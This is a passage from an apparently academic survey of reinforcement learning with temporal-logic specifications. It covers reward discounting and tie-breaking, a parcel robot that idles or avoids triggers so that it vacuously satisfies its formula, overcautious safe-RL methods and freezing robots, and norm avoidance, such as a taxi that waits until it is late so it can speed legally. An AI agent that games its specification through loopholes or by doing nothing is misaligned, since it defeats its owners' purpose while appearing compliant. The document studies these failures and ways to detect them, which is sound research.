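In Jothimurugan and colleagues' example, discounting favours the less reliable action because its reward comes sooner. Voloshin and colleagues show that discounting can also favour a less reliable action because it is rewarded more often. In their example, action A always leads to an accepting state, which the agent then revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The expected discounted rewards are 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, these are 50.25 and 60, so a reward-maximising agent chooses B, which fails 40% of the time. B has the higher expected reward whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). Voloshin and colleagues give the threshold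 as 1/2 for every γ, but that is only the limit as γ approaches 1.

Their remedy, *eventual discounting*, applies the discount only at visits to accepting states, so the time between visits no longer matters. A now earns 100 and B earns 60, in proportion to their satisfaction probabilities. They prove that (1 − γ) times the expected reward differs from the satisfaction probability by at most log(1/γ) times the average number of visits to accepting states on traces that fail the specification.

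Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and discount later rewards by γ_B. All other states give no reward and discount by γ, which is much closer to 1. As both factors approach 1 at suitable rates, the expected total discounted reward approaches the satisfaction probability. They also prove that replacing the beginning of a path with accepting states never lowers its total discounted reward. An idle robot's path consists entirely of accepting states, so no other path can have a higher total.

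The table shows each reward applied to the parcel robot. The first two discounted rewards use γ = 0.99, and the last uses the factors from Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments (0.99 and 0.99999).

| What the agent maximises | Idling | One delivery, safe floor | One delivery, risky floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 per accepting visit, ordinary discounting | 100 | 97.06 | 92.26 |
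| 1 per accepting visit, eventual discounting | 100 | 100 | 95.05 |
| Two discount factors | 1 | 0.99997 | 0.9505 |

Eventual discounting removes the extra penalty for time spent driving, but it does so by matching the satisfaction probability more closely. Driving and idling therefore tie again on the safe floor, and idling still scores higher on the risky one.

Some reward designs favour idling for other reasons. Shao and Kwiatkowska give a larger reward for each successive accepting visit until the visit count reaches a cap, which was ten in two of their three tasks. They wanted to draw the agent past accepting states that are easy to reach but lead to dead ends, and they treat a high count as a sign of a promising path. A robot that stays in the dock reaches a count of ten in ten steps, faster than any robot that delivers.

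Average reward is an alternative to discounting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Le and colleagues that LTL objectives can be translated into long-run average reward if the reward function has finite memory. Such a translation may break the tie on the safe floor in either direction. But if it guarantees the highest satisfaction probability, the resulting policy must idle on the risky floor.

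### What breaks ties in training

A training run produces a single policy, so when several policies tie for the highest satisfaction probability, something other than the formula must determine which one results. Many algorithms in this area are versions of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

If these estimates all start at zero and the robot happens to idle first, the estimate for idling rises and the robot idles again. A common precaution is to start with high values, so that untried actions look attractive. Shao and Kwiatkowska start at 0.2, twice the largest single reward. But under their reward scheme, staying in the dock forever gives a total reward of 1, so the estimate for idling can rise past 0.2. Pressing the button then no longer looks attractive, and the robot presses it only when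 it acts at random. Starting values can also be too high. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if every estimate starts at 1 and there is no discounting, Q-learning may be unable to lower any of them, so all actions look equally good.

Algorithms explore by taking random actions some of the time (10% in Shao and Kwiatkowska's experiments). The robot will therefore press the button occasionally, but at first it hasn't learned the way to the counter. Suppose it initially delivers after one press in ten. Pressing then satisfies the formula with probability 0.1, while idling satisfies it with probability 1. Pressing matches idling only once the robot delivers after every press, and a robot that stops pressing gets no more practice at delivering.

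Action penalties break the tie more predictably. Designers often add a small penalty for energy use or for each move. Delivering takes moves and waiting in the dock takes none, so any such penalty makes idling the better of two policies that previously tied.

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, can favour either policy. Bacchiani used shaping rewards whose sum over an episode depends only on where the episode starts and whether the trace satisfies the formula. He proves that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but in FrozenLake it changed which of them the agent learned. For each learned policy, he measured the share of successful traces on which the reset clause had no effect, and compared it with the average for other policies with similar satisfaction and task reward. Across 50 runs, the learned policies' share was 0.237 above that average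 when the agent received a reward only at the end, and 0.165 below it with shaping.

Which behaviour the agent learns also depends on the environment. In Bacchiani's version of Taxi, where the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, entering a maintenance-warning state obliges the agent to visit a certain location. The agent avoided the warning in every run under all three reward schemes. In OfficeWorld, where the agent can collect coffee and mail in either order, the runs split about evenly. Bacchiani also proves that a formula and a weaker version of it can share optimal policies, so retraining on the weaker one may show only which of the equally optimal policies training happened to find.

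### Adding a second objective

A designer can choose the tie-breaker by adding a reward for something the formula doesn't mention. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as the policy that earns the most task reward among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

Whether this restores the intended work depends on both the reward and the floor.

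| Floor | Task reward | Policies left after the first stage | Choice in the second stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 per parcel delivered | Idling and delivering | Delivers |
| Safe | Minus the energy used | Idling and delivering | Idles |
| Risky | 1 per parcel delivered | Only those that never press | Idles |
| Risky | Minus the energy used | Only those that never press | Idles |

The third row is the most problematic for the method, because the robot makes no deliveries even though the owners have asked for them. Even a reward of a million per parcel would not change this, because the first stage has already removed every policy that delivers.

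In practice, a deep learning algorithm can't first list the best policies and then compare them. Shah and colleagues therefore maximise the sum R + λV, where R is the expected task reward and V is the expected reward for the formula under eventual discounting. They prove that this gives the same result as the two stages if λ is large enough. Suppose every policy outside the first-stage set falls short of the best V by more than ε. Choosing such a policy then lowers λV by more than λε. If λε exceeds the largest possible gain in R, no policy outside the set can maximise the sum.

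Suppose the parcel robot earns a reward of 1 per parcel and satisfaction probability takes the place of V. Idling scores λ and always pressing scores 0.95 + 0.95λ, so pressing is better when λ is below 19. If the robot must either always press or never press, ε can be anything up to 0.05, and the theorem guarantees idling for every λ above 20, close to the true threshold. If the robot can press with any probability, there is no gap ε, because pressing rarely enough brings the satisfaction probability arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem then doesn't apply, though the better choice still switches from pressing to idling at λ = 19.

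Since ε is usually unknown, Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune. In Flat World, their simplest environment, the agent has to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding a blue one, and it earns task reward in small purple regions. With λ = 100, it collected a task reward of 62.7 but never completed a round of the three colours. With λ = 300, it completed 2.0 rounds on average, and its task reward fell to 37.2. For the baseline methods, they chose the λ that gave the best result on the formula and used task reward only to break ties. For the parcel robot on the risky floor, this rule would reject every λ that leads to a delivery.

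Their main contribution, CyclER, deals with the opposite failure, in which the agent ignores the formula. It lists the routes through the automaton that lead to an accepting state or from one accepting state to the next. After each episode, it finds the route on which the agent got furthest and rewards each step the agent completed. An agent that has reached red and then green, but not yet yellow, receives a reward of 1/3 twice. Without this shaping, an agent trained on both rewards collected 103.4 in task reward in Flat World and completed no rounds. With CyclER it collected 45.3 and completed 2.0. When they removed the task reward, it completed 2.2 rounds but collected only 27.4, so the task reward did improve how the agent carried out the task.

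All the formulas in these experiments require the agent to keep visiting certain places, so an idle agent can't satisfy them, but it can satisfy the parcel formula. Staying in clear counts as a one-step route from an accepting state to itself, so CyclER would give a reward of 1 for every step in the dock. A delivery gives 1/2 for the press and 1/2 on arrival, about the same total reward as one step of waiting.

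Permitting a small chance of failure is another way to get deliveries on the risky floor. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises reward while keeping an expected cost at or below a limit d. Suppose a shift costs 1 if it violates the parcel formula and 0 otherwise. If the robot presses with probability q, the expected cost is q(1 − r), so q can be at most d/(1 − r). With a limit of 0.05, the robot can attempt a delivery on every shift, and with a limit of 0.02, it can attempt one on 40% of shifts. With a limit of zero, it goes back to the dock.

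*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) keeps the strict two-stage order but restricts the formulas to *absolute liveness* properties, which hold or fail regardless of any finite beginning of the trace. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these conditions the best satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1, since an agent that fails can try again. The first stage therefore can't rule out the working policies as too risky before the second objective is considered.

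The parcel formula is outside this class because a crash violates it permanently. For such formulas, Kazemi and colleagues suggest requiring only that they hold from some point on. The parcel robot's specification would then be even weaker, since the robot could abandon its first parcel halfway across the floor, idle forever and satisfy the new formula.

### Is the indifference useful?

*Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the CyclER paper, argues for leaving choices open. The formula defines what counts as achieving the task, and the reward determines the best way to do it. On this view, having many policies tie on satisfaction probability is an advantage. For example, a formula that fixed the order of coffee and mail in OfficeWorld could rule out the shorter route for no benefit.

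This argument works when every trace that satisfies the formula completes the task, as in Flat World, where every such trace visits all three colours. It doesn't work for the parcel formula, because the reward then has to determine whether the robot does the task at all. The paper's example of a reward to optimise is energy consumption, which would keep the parcel robot in the dock.

Rewarding the robot for each parcel would get it moving on the safe floor, but the hand-written reward would then define the task, and the formula would only limit how the robot may do it. Li, Vasile and Belta turned to formulas because agents exploit hand-written rewards. For example, if the owners reward every arrival on the counter, the robot might learn to knock a parcel off and put it back.

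On the risky floor, idling is more likely to satisfy the formula than delivering unless r is exactly 1, which is unlikely for a real robot. A smaller λ or a tolerance for failure can make delivery the best choice again, but the owners then have to decide how many deliveries are worth one failure, and the formula gives no basis for choosing that number. At λ = 19, one failure counts as much as 19 deliveries, whether the failure is a crash or a late parcel.

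## Avoiding triggers and staying inactive

The parcel robot can violate G(req → F del) only after it has pressed the button. Without the crash clause, the automaton keeps two of its three states, clear and pending. In clear, the accepting state, no delivery is due. In pending, the robot still has to make a delivery. Only a button press can move the automaton from clear to pending.

Bacchiani tracks the same information by rewriting the formula after each step so that it states only what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Before any press, this is the original formula. A press changes it to F del ∧ G(req → F del), and a delivery then removes the first conjunct. A shift spent in the dock leaves the formula unchanged, however long it lasts.

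### How a learner comes to avoid the trigger

Early in training the robot drives badly, so most presses end in failure. It can reduce its failures by driving better or by pressing less. Driving better requires a series of correct moves, while pressing less requires changing only one choice at the start of the shift.

The satisfaction probability, 1 − q(1 − r), quantifies this imbalance. Lowering the press rate q raises the probability at a rate of 1 − r, and improving the delivery rate r raises it at a rate of q. Suppose the robot presses on half its shifts and delivers after one press in ten. The two rates are then 0.9 and 0.5, so a small decrease in q raises the probability more than an equal increase in r. Once the robot presses on only 5% of shifts, the rates are 0.9 and 0.05, and learning to drive would barely raise the probability.

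Random exploration gives learners some continued practice, but designers usually reduce it as training proceeds. Bacchiani's learners take random actions 30% of the time at first and 2% at the end. Suppose the parcel robot follows that schedule over 10,000 shifts. It makes one choice per shift among four options (press, stay, roll about, end the shift) and stays put unless the choice is random. It would press about 72 times in the first thousand shifts and eight or nine times in the last thousand.

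The same thing can happen when a perfectly safe way of responding exists. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) proves this for an idealised version of constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard safe reinforcement learning method. While its policy is unsafe, CPO ignores reward and takes whichever small step reduces expected cost the most. In the paper's example, an agent can enter a state where one action incurs a cost and another does not. The best policy always enters and then takes the harmless action. But as long as the agent sometimes takes the harmful one, entering more often raises the cost, so CPO never makes it do so. An agent that initially enters half the time can never earn more than half the best possible reward.

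Their remedy is to require only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction at each step, 75% in their main experiments, which leaves the agent room to correct its behaviour inside the state. They prove that in finite environments the idealised method reaches the highest reward available at the lowest achievable cost. This guarantee would fix their example, but not the case of the parcel robot on the risky floor. Even the robot's best driving fails 5% of the time, so the lowest-cost policies never press.

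Other methods subtract λ times the cost from the reward, and raise λ while the cost is above a limit. If the limit is zero, as Wagner and colleagues point out, λ can never fall. For a robot that gains 1 per parcel and loses λ per failure, pressing is worthwhile only if λ is below r/(1 − r). That threshold is again 19 for a robot that delivers 95% of the time, but only 0.11 for a beginner that delivers 10% of the time. At λ = 1, the beginner should therefore stay in the dock, although it should go out if it were skilled. While it stays there, it incurs no cost, so λ remains at 1, and it gets no practice. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) explain more generally that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in a local optimum and deter it from exploring risky regions with high rewards.

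### Triggers the agent does not control

These calculations assume that only the robot can press the button. Suppose instead that customers press it, at most once per shift, and that the robot cannot influence when they do. If a request comes on half of shifts, an idle robot satisfies the formula only on the other half. A robot that answers every request satisfies it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975.

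| Source of requests | Idle robot | Robot that delivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot itself | 1 | 0.95 |
| Customers, on 50% of shifts | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| Customers, on 1% of shifts | 0.99 | 0.9995 |

Even a poor driver again has an incentive to work. If requests come on half of all shifts, a robot that succeeds once in ten attempts scores 0.55, which is better than idling, and its score rises as its driving improves. If requests come on 1% of shifts, the incentive remains but is less than 0.01, and a learner could easily miss it.

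The robot can influence how often requests come without pressing the button itself. If it can park against the button, it might cut the chance of a request from 0.5 to 0.1. Delivering on the remaining requests then raises its score from 0.975 to 0.995. The best policy is then to keep most customers away from the button and serve the rest, because fewer requests mean a higher score as long as deliveries can fail.

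An agent can also control a trigger without being free to avoid it. In Bacchiani's Water Tank environment, a controller has to keep the water level within bounds. Two clauses require that after each switch between open and closed, the controller stay in the new mode for at least two more steps. The controller chooses when to switch, but the tank's dynamics force it to switch to keep the level within bounds. The controllers trained on the formula almost always satisfied it, and both clauses were triggered on every successful run.

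Sometimes the agent controls the trigger but not the required response. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the traffic rule G(intersection → F green), which requires that a green light eventually follow whenever the car enters an intersection. Because the car can't change the lights, it can make the formula more likely to hold only by entering fewer intersections or choosing when to enter them. A car that never enters one satisfies the formula with certainty.

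### Doing nothing at all

Inactivity is the extreme case of avoiding triggers. An idle robot satisfies plain prohibitions, and if nothing happens around it, it satisfies every response formula too. It fails only clauses that require something unconditionally, such as F q.

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* is one of the works that use both kinds of objective.

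That 2026 paper evaluates agents on G ¬bomb, which requires them only to avoid bomb cells, and on G ¬bomb ∧ F goal, which also requires them to reach a goal. An agent that never leaves a safe starting cell satisfies the first formula but fails the second, so a perfect score on G ¬bomb is no evidence that an agent can navigate.

All this assumes that standing still is safe, which it often isn't. A quadcopter that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Some triggers also occur while a robot is idle. Under G(battery_low → F charging), a robot that waits away from its charger will eventually run low on battery and have to move.

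### Shields and penalties

A *shield* checks each action an agent chooses and replaces any that might violate a safety formula. Suppose the parcel robot's shield blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of leading to a crash. Pressing the button starts a drive with a 2% crash risk, so the shield blocks the press, and the robot can only stay, roll about the bay or end the shift. A shield that checked only the risk of the next move might allow the drive, because a 2% risk spread evenly over three moves is less than 1% per move.

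A robot that is already moving can run out of permitted actions too. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes it in planners trained by reinforcement learning, where the robot stops or becomes overly cautious because most nearby actions look risky, for instance when people surround it. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) explain that a denser crowd leaves fewer collision-free velocities for planners that calculate them. If none remain, the planner minimises risk by halting. They add that large collision penalties can also make a learned policy freeze.

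Heavy penalties don't always produce an idle agent. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, tested two existing methods on a formula that requires three simulated robots to reach a goal and never enter an obstacle region. One method subtracts 1,000 for each unsafe step, and it succeeded in 0%, 15% and 9% of runs on the three robots. The other ends the episode after a violation, and it succeeded in less than 4% of runs on each robot. Manganaris and colleagues attribute the failures to robots entering the obstacles. A robot that stood still would also have failed this formula, so we can't tell from the success rates alone whether the robots entered the obstacles or stayed idle.

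Some safety mechanisms force the agent to act. A *control barrier function* normally corrects an agent's commands to keep it inside a safe region, where it may stand still indefinitely. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a version that also enforces deadlines. This version compares the time left with the time the agent would need to reach its target in the worst case, and steers the agent there when the margin runs out. In one simulation, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. It satisfied this requirement 99.56% of the time during training, and the rare failures were slightly late arrivals. The agent earned less reward for its main job of monitoring a goal region, because it had to keep leaving. The mechanism rules out standing still, but it forces only the charger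 visits, so the monitoring still depends on the reward.

### Documented cases

The clearest measurements of overcautious agents come from work that doesn't use temporal logic. Wagner and colleagues compared their method with ten others on simulated robots, with the permitted cost set to zero, which is equivalent to requiring G ¬unsafe with probability 1. They trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. They then measured the share of episodes without a violation and the average reward, counting the reward as zero in any episode with a violation.

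| Task | Method | Episodes without a violation | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Circle | CPO | 99% | 0.96 |
| Car Circle | SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | C-TRPO | 100% | 4.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | SB-TRPO | 100% | 860 |
| Point Goal | CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |

On the first two tasks, the cautious methods (CPO and its variant C-TRPO) gave up most of the reward for no gain in safety. The two policies on each task would score the same under a formula that only prohibited violations. On Point Goal, the higher reward came with more violations. CPO isn't always overcautious, since it earned a reward of 880 on Hopper Velocity without a violation. The rewards don't show whether a low-scoring robot stood still or moved aimlessly.

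Wagner and colleagues also found that, on Car Circle, most policy updates by CPO and C-TRPO were at right angles to the direction that would improve reward, or pointed away from it. This fits their account that these methods spend much of training reducing cost and ignoring the task. Raising the permitted cost to 15 did not solve the problem. The methods became less safe on the easier tasks without a substantial gain in reward, and clearly less safe on the harder ones with a modest gain.

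Crowd navigation tests can measure freezing directly. *HiCrowd* (2026) tested planners on 500 episodes built from recordings of real pedestrians, who did not react to the robot. An episode failed if the robot hit someone or took more than three times as long as a straight walk to the goal. The last two columns below show the results of applying two formulas to the published rates.

| Planner | Collided | Timed out | G ¬collision | G ¬collision ∧ F goal |
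| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPC | 9% | 15% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| ORCA | 26% | 13% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| HiCrowd | 12% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

MPC repeatedly plans a short way ahead towards the goal, ORCA chooses velocities that avoid collisions, and HiCrowd uses reinforcement learning to pick a group of pedestrians to follow. MPC satisfies the safety formula most often, although it fails to arrive in time in 15% of episodes. When the formula also requires reaching the goal, HiCrowd leads by 12 points. MPC was completely still in only 5.6% of time steps, so a planner can miss many of its goals without spending much time frozen.

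Getting a robot to move can make it less safe. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy among 11 to 16 pedestrians in an arena three metres square, and tested it with up to 21. The policy reached the goal in more than 99% of episodes, but in only 86% did it get there without a collision. They report that ORCA was very safe in their tests but froze much more often.

The evidence from agents trained with temporal logic is weaker. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports results from CARLA, a driving simulator, with three seeds per method. With LTL constraints focused on collisions, the car travelled a distance of 0.07, compared with 12.79 for one of the paper's two main configurations, which completed about 24% of its route. The collision-focused car's average constraint cost rounded to zero, as we would expect from a car that barely moved. But its collision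 rate was still 0.233 and varied widely between seeds, so it had not just learned to be safe by standing still. The paper does not discuss this result.

Two of the paper's baselines also illustrate the problem. TIRL-PPO had an average speed of 0.07, which the paper attributes to freezing. Yet it travelled nearly as far as a car trained with ordinary PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints, and completed more of its route (8.3% against 1.3%), so it was moving slowly rather than standing still. The other baseline overrides dangerous actions with fallbacks such as hard braking. It travelled 2.38, compared with 6.58 for ordinary PPO, and had a higher collision rate (0.408 against 0.262). The paper attributes both results to sudden stops, so braking was not a safe default in this traffic.

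Trigger avoidance, unlike inactivity, has direct evidence from temporal logic. Bacchiani's Taxi agents always avoided the maintenance warning but still completed their pickups and drop-offs.

### When avoidance is right

Vacuous satisfaction may be what the designer wants, as with a taxi that never needs maintenance, or a parcel robot that never crashes and so never needs a repair, provided it still does its work. Li and colleagues give the example of an office robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, and learns to make messes first. Under G(mess → F clean), a robot that keeps the office free of messes satisfies the formula vacuously, which is the desired behavior. If the designer required the formula to be satisfied non-vacuously on every shift, the robot would have to start making messes again.

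To tell good avoidance from bad, we can compare a shift in which the trigger never happens with an otherwise identical shift in which it happens and the required response follows.

| Formula | Shift the owners prefer | Avoiding the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G(crash → F repair) | No crash | is right |
| G(mess → F clean) | No mess | is right |
| G(req → F del) | A request and a delivery | defeats the purpose |
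| G(act → F reset) in FrozenLake | Either | is harmless |

The two shifts must be the same except for whether the robot crashes, so the number of parcels delivered must match too. Otherwise a robot that avoids crashes by never leaving the dock would seem to pass. The owners are right to prefer a shift without a crash, but they should also count the missed deliveries against this robot.

This comparison depends on the owners' preferences, so running the robot can't settle it. Experiments can show whether the policy influences the trigger and whether the agent can respond to it:

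1. Count how often the trigger happens under the trained policy, under a random policy and under one that does nothing. A large difference means that the policy influences the trigger. Similar counts suggest that the environment causes it, though some untested policy might still prevent it.
2. Start some episodes immediately after the trigger, and count how often the response follows. For the parcel robot, this means starting it on the floor with the button already pressed.

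Bacchiani recommends tests that force the trigger because a policy that avoids it has not shown how it behaves when the clause applies. This is true even when avoiding the trigger is desirable. For example, a robot that has never crashed in training may be unable to make a repair, and its owners would want to know that before it crashes.

Even when the policy influences the trigger, the agent may have little choice if it must satisfy the formula often enough. Bacchiani measures this by finding the smallest share of successful traces on which the clause is satisfied vacuously, among all policies that satisfy the formula with at least a chosen probability. For the parcel robot on the risky floor, this minimum is 1 if the owners demand certainty, because the robot must then never press. If they accept 0.99, the robot may press on up to a fifth of its shifts, and the minimum is about 0.81. If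 they accept 0.95, it may press on every shift, and the minimum is 0.

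## Creating an exception to escape a norm

Many rules have exceptions. For example, a car must not drive on the pavement unless the road is blocked. In LTL this is G(pavement → blocked), which is equivalent to G(¬blocked → ¬pavement). Blocking the road makes the antecedent of the second formula, ¬blocked, false. Logically, this is the same as leaving the parcel robot's button alone.

A robot that avoids its trigger does less than its owners wanted, whereas an agent that creates an exception goes on to do what the rule prohibits. Designers usually prohibit things an agent would otherwise gain from, so the task reward gives the agent a reason to create the exception.

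Suppose the parcel robot's owners add the rule that it must not drive fast unless its parcel is late, G(fast → late). They also penalize it for every step it spends on the floor, but not for time in the dock. The plan that satisfies the rule with the smallest penalty is to wait in the dock until the parcel is late and then drive fast to the counter. The table shows the vacuity test applied to a shift in which the robot does this and to one in which it doesn't deliberately make the parcel late. Replacing late with false gives G ¬fast, and replacing fast with true gives G late.

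| What the robot does | Trace | G(fast → late) | G ¬fast | G late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves at once and drives slowly | ∅, {req}, ∅, ∅, {del}, ∅ | true | true | false |
| Waits until late, then drives fast | ∅, ∅, {late}, {late, req}, {late, fast}, {late, del} | true | false | false |

The test flags the honest robot because that robot never drives fast and so never needs the exception. The trace of the robot that waits violates both strengthenings, which makes it an interesting witness. A vacuity test can't detect this kind of evasion, because the exception affects whether the formula holds.

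### From cottage rules to learning agents

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, traces the problem to the 1990s and deontic logic, the study of reasoning about obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot discussed rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, and if there is a fence, it must be white. The second rule is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies when somebody breaks another rule. An owner with a white fence has still broken the first rule.

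Suppose, by contrast, that the rules also include an exception allowing dog owners to have a fence. An owner who wants a fence can then get a dog and put up the fence without breaking any rule. Later researchers in deontic logic therefore asked whether the agent controls the condition on which a norm depends.

In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) gave the problem its name in this field. In *norm avoidance*, a learning agent follows a norm's formal rules but uses a loophole to circumvent its purpose.

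### Vegan Pac-Man and the waiting taxi

The best-known illustration uses the arcade game Pac-Man. The player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, but a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Alcaraz's version makes one exception, which allows Pac-Man to eat an orange ghost next to it in order to protect itself. An agent rewarded for points then has a reason to approach orange ghosts. The exception is also very broad, since Pac-Man must get close to any ghost to eat it.

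This case is an argument, not an experiment. Alcaraz attributes it to *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), but that paper contains no such exception. Neufeld and colleagues gave a trained Pac-Man a *normative supervisor*, a program that at each step removes the actions that would break a norm. If every action would break one, it allows those that do the least harm. Pac-Man can still eat a ghost, for example when trapped in a corridor between two scared ones.

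Two of the experiments come close to this idea. In "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man may eat any ghost once it has broken the vegan rule. In "switch", it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first one it ate.

| Rule | Violations | Ghosts eaten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vegan | not listed | about 43 |
| All-or-nothing | 55 | 97 |
| Switch | 57 | 68 |

Under the plain vegan rule, the number of ghosts eaten is a good guide to the number of violations, so the permissions seem to have led to more first violations. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the extra reward, which influenced learning and led Pac-Man into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is plausible, but a difference of 12 to 14 violations in 1,000 games could easily be chance. In these experiments Pac-Man also has to break the rule to trigger the exception, so the violation count still includes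 the first violation.

Alcaraz's thesis contains a cleaner observation. A simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid has to collect a passenger and take them to a building. It must not speed unless it is late, and it counts as late if it is carrying a passenger in the evening. The taxi loses one point for each step, or half a point at the higher speed. In a variant called Taxi-B, it loses no points for steps until the passenger is on board.

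After two million training steps, the taxi had learned to wait for evening, pick up the passenger and then speed. It achieved the highest possible reward, 140.5, without any violations. The pickup and delivery are worth 145 points together, so the taxi lost 4.5 points on the trip, compared with 9 at the legal speed. Waiting carried no penalty, so even this small difference was enough to make it worthwhile.

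The taxi's learning method ranked avoiding violations strictly above reward. This did not prevent norm avoidance, because speeding in the evening is not a violation. This is one learned policy in one small environment, but it shows that norm avoidance can arise in training without anyone deliberately introducing it.

Alcaraz also counts an agent in Neufeld's *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (2024) as an earlier example. That agent reportedly broke norms in *normative deadlocks* it could have avoided. A deadlock is a state in which every available action violates a norm. Neufeld's example is a self-driving car that follows a one-way street to a private road, where it must either trespass or reverse illegally. I think this is a different problem, because the car is counted as violating a norm and the taxi isn't.

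### When an agent is responsible for an exception

To define norm avoidance precisely, Alcaraz separates three things that can happen at a step:

- *Defeat*: an exception holds, so the norm does not apply.
- *Non-compliance*: the agent does what the norm prohibits, whether or not an exception holds.
- *Violation*: the agent fails to comply and no exception holds.

When the taxi speeds in the evening, it neither complies with the speed limit nor violates it. Non-compliance with a defeated norm counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. One excuse is that something outside the agent defeated the norm and no compliant route to the goal exists. The other is that the agent itself defeated the norm while following a compliant path to a goal it could not have reached compliantly any other way. The thesis's wording requires both excuses, but the thesis accepts behaviour in one of its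 own test cases where only the second holds, so either must be enough.

The definition depends on who defeated the norm. In Alcaraz's test, the agent learns a value Q_D for each action, which is 0 if the norm will stay in force and −1 if an exception is certain to arise. The agent is responsible for the defeat if another action available at the time had a higher Q_D than the one it took.

Suppose the parcel robot becomes late with probability 0.1 if it sets off at once, and with probability 1 if it waits. Setting off at once then has value −0.1, and waiting has value −1. A robot that waits is therefore responsible for being late, and the method keeps it marked as responsible for the rest of the episode. A robot that sets off at once and gets stuck behind a forklift is not responsible, so it may drive fast.

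The value depends on whether an exception arises, not on how long it lasts. Otherwise an agent with a longer route would seem more responsible just because the norm stayed defeated for more steps.

The test has no tolerance for small differences. If a second route has a 0.11 chance of making the robot late, a robot that takes it is fully responsible for any delay, although that choice added only one percentage point to the risk. Learned values also contain errors, and an error of that size could change the verdict.

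### Six cases and three methods

Alcaraz proposes three methods that use this test. All are *lexicographic*, meaning that the agent keeps only the actions that are best on the first criterion, chooses among those by the second, and so on.

1. Lex minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms whose defeat the agent is responsible for, and then maximises reward.
2. Lex-C adds two criteria before reward. The agent should reach as many goals as possible, and then minimise all non-compliance, whoever caused the exception.
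3. Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses the agent if it defeated the norm on a compliant path to another goal.

The thesis tests them on six cases, which differ in who defeats the norm, whether a compliant route to the goal exists, and whether a second goal requires defeating the norm. In the smart grid cases, a household may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. It can deliberately take slightly less than that amount, then buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise. In the tram cases, a tram may speed only when it is behind schedule.

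| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Road blocked, no detour | Drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Road blocked, detour exists | Take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Household takes too little in order to buy | Take the full amount, don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. Household takes less to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
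| 5. Tram waits for more passengers, then speeds | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. Tram waits at a busy stop | Wait, keep to the limit, shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The totals match the paths that the thesis lists for each method. Lex fails the second case because the car did not block the road. Driving on the pavement therefore carries no penalty under the first two criteria, and the shorter route earns more reward. Lex-C selects the detour because it also counts non-compliance under exceptions the agent didn't cause. In the fourth case, Lex and Lex-C treat the household as responsible for taking less energy, so they forbid the purchase. Lex-O allows it because sharing with neighbours was a goal in its own right. Alcaraz accepts that some readers may disagree about this case, and they could use Lex-C instead.

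Lex-O's perfect score is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Each case is an environment with only a handful of states and deterministic actions. Alcaraz also built the cases from the same distinctions as the definition, so they test whether each method implements the definition, not whether the definition covers the loopholes a real agent would find.

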